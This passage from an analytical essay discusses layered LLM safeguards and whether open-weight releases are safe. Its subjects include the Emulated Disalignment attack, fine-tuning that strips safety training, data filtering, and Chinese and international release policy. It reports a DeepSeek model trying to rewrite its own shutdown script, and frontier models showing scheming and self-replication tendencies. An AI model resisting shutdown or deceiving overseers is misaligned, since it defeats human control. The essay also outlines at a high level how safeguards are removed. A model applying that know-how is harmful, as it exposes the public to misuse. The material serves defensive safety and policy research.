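The middle layer guides the model as it writes, without changing its parameters. The most common method is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Other methods show the model examples of safe answers, or estimate how safe possible continuations are and adjust the token probabilities to favour the safer ones. Weak-to-strong search would fit in this layer if its small models had safety training.

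The outer layer filters the model's inputs and outputs. Some filters are simple rules, such as rejecting prompts so improbable as text that they are likely to be machine-generated attack strings. Others are classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation tool, which was one of the two judges in the Emulated Disalignment experiments.

Dong and colleagues list Emulated Disalignment among the training-time attacks because it imitates the result of harmful fine-tuning, although it involves no training. They consider it more dangerous than ordinary fine-tuning because it is easier to pass on. An attacker has to share only a short program, since the models are already public.

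Researchers mainly measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw harmful content from the model. People can judge the answers, or a program can look for stock refusal phrases and count everything else as a success. The program misses refusals that are worded differently, so researchers also use language models or trained classifiers as judges. Researchers also check whether an attack still works after small changes in wording, how long it takes, and whether a harmful answer relates to the request. The last check is relevant to Emulated Disalignment, whose reversed models often gave harmful replies to innocent questions.

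The survey lists needless refusals and the lack of a common evaluation standard as open problems. Without one, results can change with the version of GPT used as the judge and the instructions it gets.

### Who controls each layer

A company that hosts a model controls all three layers. Its users only send and receive text, and it can change the system prompt or the filters at any time. Sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But the outer layers do help. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters on.

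Anyone running an open-weight model can drop the system prompt and the filters without any skill, so safety rests on the inner layer, which Emulated Disalignment claims to reverse. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which puts it in these terms.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They treat safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release. The remaining risk then depends largely on whether safety training survives when others train the model further.

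The contrast between hosted and open models isn't absolute. Some companies let customers fine-tune their hosted models, and in one experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), fine-tuning removed a closed model's protections. A business that builds a service on an open-weight model can add filters around it. Those filters protect the business's customers, but they don't stop someone who downloads the same model to misuse it.

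### Withholding the pretrained version

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the field should reconsider open access to language models, even safety-aligned ones. They argue that safety training is not enough to make a release safe, because an attacker can exploit a strong pretrained model and its aligned version together. They were disputing the view of Meta's Llama 2 team that open release, when done safely, "will be a net benefit to society".

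If the risk comes from releasing the pretrained and aligned models together, a developer could release only the aligned model. Emulated disalignment would then have no pretrained model to compare it with, unless the attacker found another one with the same vocabulary.

But the attacker could simply fine-tune the aligned model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, and others needed only about a hundred harmful examples. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker doesn't have to collect these examples, because the right prompts will get the aligned model to write them.

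Withholding the pretrained version of a model with ordinary safety training achieves little, because attackers who can't use the training-free attack can still remove the safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. This is harder for the largest models, which take serious hardware and expertise to fine-tune, but one capable team can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download.

This would change if developers found a form of safety training that resisted fine-tuning. If the pretrained model were also published, an attacker could avoid that resistance by starting from it instead. Tamper-resistant safety training would therefore be useful only if the pretrained model were withheld, though withholding it is a poor defence by itself. Withholding it would also prevent outside researchers from computing the implicit reward, which is one way to check what alignment has changed.

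### Added risk and the benefits of openness

The harm a release adds also depends on what attackers already have. Tse and colleagues call this added harm marginal risk. If a new open model can only do what cheap public tools already do, releasing it adds very little risk, even if its safeguards are easy to remove. A model more capable than the best closed models would call for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Total risk can still climb over a series of releases when each one looks acceptable compared with the last.

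By this standard, Emulated Disalignment is weak evidence against releasing any particular model today. It mainly makes a model produce text it would otherwise refuse to write. If a model lacks information about culturing a virus, reversing its refusals will not supply it. For a new model, the more important question is how much harm it could do without any safeguards.

Tse and colleagues want developers to answer this by attacking their own models before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, and reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach its high capability thresholds.

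Tse and colleagues tell developers to try attacks that alter a model or build a new one from it, including fine-tuning, pruning and merging. A developer could try all of these without testing for emulated disalignment, which combines the outputs of two models without altering either.

Releasing open weights also has benefits, including research such as Emulated Disalignment. Zhou and colleagues could study four model families because the developers had published both the pre-trained and safety-aligned versions of each. They suggest that the attack could also help defenders by producing harmful text for use in safety training.

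Some interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and thorough audits of a developer's safety claims need direct access to the parameters. Organizations with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on their own machines, security teams can adapt one to find weaknesses in their systems, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can fine-tune one for themselves. Tse and colleagues also list as a benefit that open release leaves fewer decisions about AI to a handful of firms and countries. They omit loss of control from their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

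I think the benefits of releasing weights clearly outweigh the risks for models well behind the frontier, because attackers have alternatives and researchers still learn a lot. This is much less certain for models near the frontier. Most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with what is already available, so estimates of the added risk depend largely on judgement.

### Filtering the pretraining data

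The survey's innermost layer is training that teaches a model to behave safely. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to intervene earlier, by keeping the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A filter flagged documents containing at least two keywords linked to dangerous biology. The strict version dropped all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which let the harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

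The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within several hundred steps.

One of the alternatives was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. This durability matters for honest users too, since a company that adapts a model for its own purposes could otherwise remove a safeguard without noticing.

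Someone can get around filtering by supplying the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods work better together, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may add little in such cases, because a person who can search for the passage can also read it.

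An attempt to go further and teach the models false biology failed. Training on the invented documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

Filtering should still work against emulated disalignment when the harm depends on knowledge, because combining two models can't recover facts that neither has learned. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. Filtering would not prevent insults or hateful remarks, which take no special knowledge.

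Researchers now disagree about how much filtering slows an attacker. In the 2026 re-examination of filtered models, a filtered model learned the attacker's data almost as quickly as an unfiltered one. Differences between the tests may partly explain the conflicting results. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and then asked separate exam questions, while the later test measured accuracy on the attacker's own data. Multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy for the ability to do harm. Filtering still looks like the most promising defence for open weights, but I would not rely on the 10,000-step figure to hold against a determined attacker.

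### Tamper-resistant training

Other researchers are trying to make safety training harder to remove, with poor results so far. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Even when a model has forgotten it, the protection can fail if a prompt supplies the missing facts. The usual tests can also lead reviewers to overestimate how durable these defences are.

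One newer idea is to confine risky abilities to separate modules during pretraining and leave those modules out of the release, but it has worked only at small scale. Another, not yet demonstrated on a frontier model, is to encrypt the parameters so that the model runs only with an authorized key.

Developers have begun to use some of these protections in real releases anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their effectiveness against real-world attacks as uncertain and lists this as a key evidence gap.

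### Current policy on open weights

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to monitor them and act later. At the time, open models trailed the frontier by more in absolute ability than they do now, though not always by more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best of them about a year behind closed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders, nobody can recall the weights, and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

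The question is most pressing in China, whose AI industry has relied on open release. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in a Chinese standards roadmap about the abuse of open-source models. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that by July 2026 some analysts thought the rules might soon change.

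So far the authorities have chosen guidance. In September the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework puts innovation first while treating risk prevention as its starting point. It also aims to make the open-source ecosystem safer and lists prohibited uses of downloaded models, as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) explains. The framework is not binding, but a legal scholar interviewed there expects regulators to use it as a yardstick. A list of prohibited uses may influence companies, but it will hardly stop an anonymous attacker.

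Chinese developers have gone further. In August 2026, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened the model more widely, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek announced on 3 December that its models will need separate approvals for online service and for open release. It will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models, which is in practice a marginal-risk test.

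These policies partly meet the call to reconsider open access, since even companies committed to openness no longer treat it as automatic. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the safeguards stronger once the weights are out.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and releases

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which produced Emulated Disalignment, develops its own framework for frontier risks with Concordia AI. Version 2.0, from July 2026, sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. For models in the yellow zone, it relies on checking users' identities, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. These measures require someone to host the model, so they largely stop working when anyone can download the weights.

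Tse and colleagues wrote their companion guide for that case. They would allow full open release only if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards or fine-tuned the model for harm. Yellow-zone models would get a restricted or staged release, and models that crossed a red line would not be released. They also set a lower threshold for calling a capability dangerous when the weights will be public. This is a better response to Emulated Disalignment than a general move away from open release, because it assumes that safety training can fail.

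The laboratory has also applied its framework to other developers' models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it assessed models in seven risk areas and found that none had crossed a red line, though several reasoning models had entered the yellow zone for self-replication or for strategic deception and scheming. Jing Shao co-wrote both the conversation-safety survey and the February 2026 edition of the framework report (Liu, Yu and colleagues), so the two lines of work overlap somewhat.

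The laboratory has itself released the kind of model pair that Emulated Disalignment exploits. In January 2024 it published InternLM2 in pretrained and chat versions, each with 7 and 20 billion parameters. The Emulated Disalignment paper, which questions such releases, appeared the following month. It did not test InternLM2, but anyone who had downloaded both versions had the two models the method requires.
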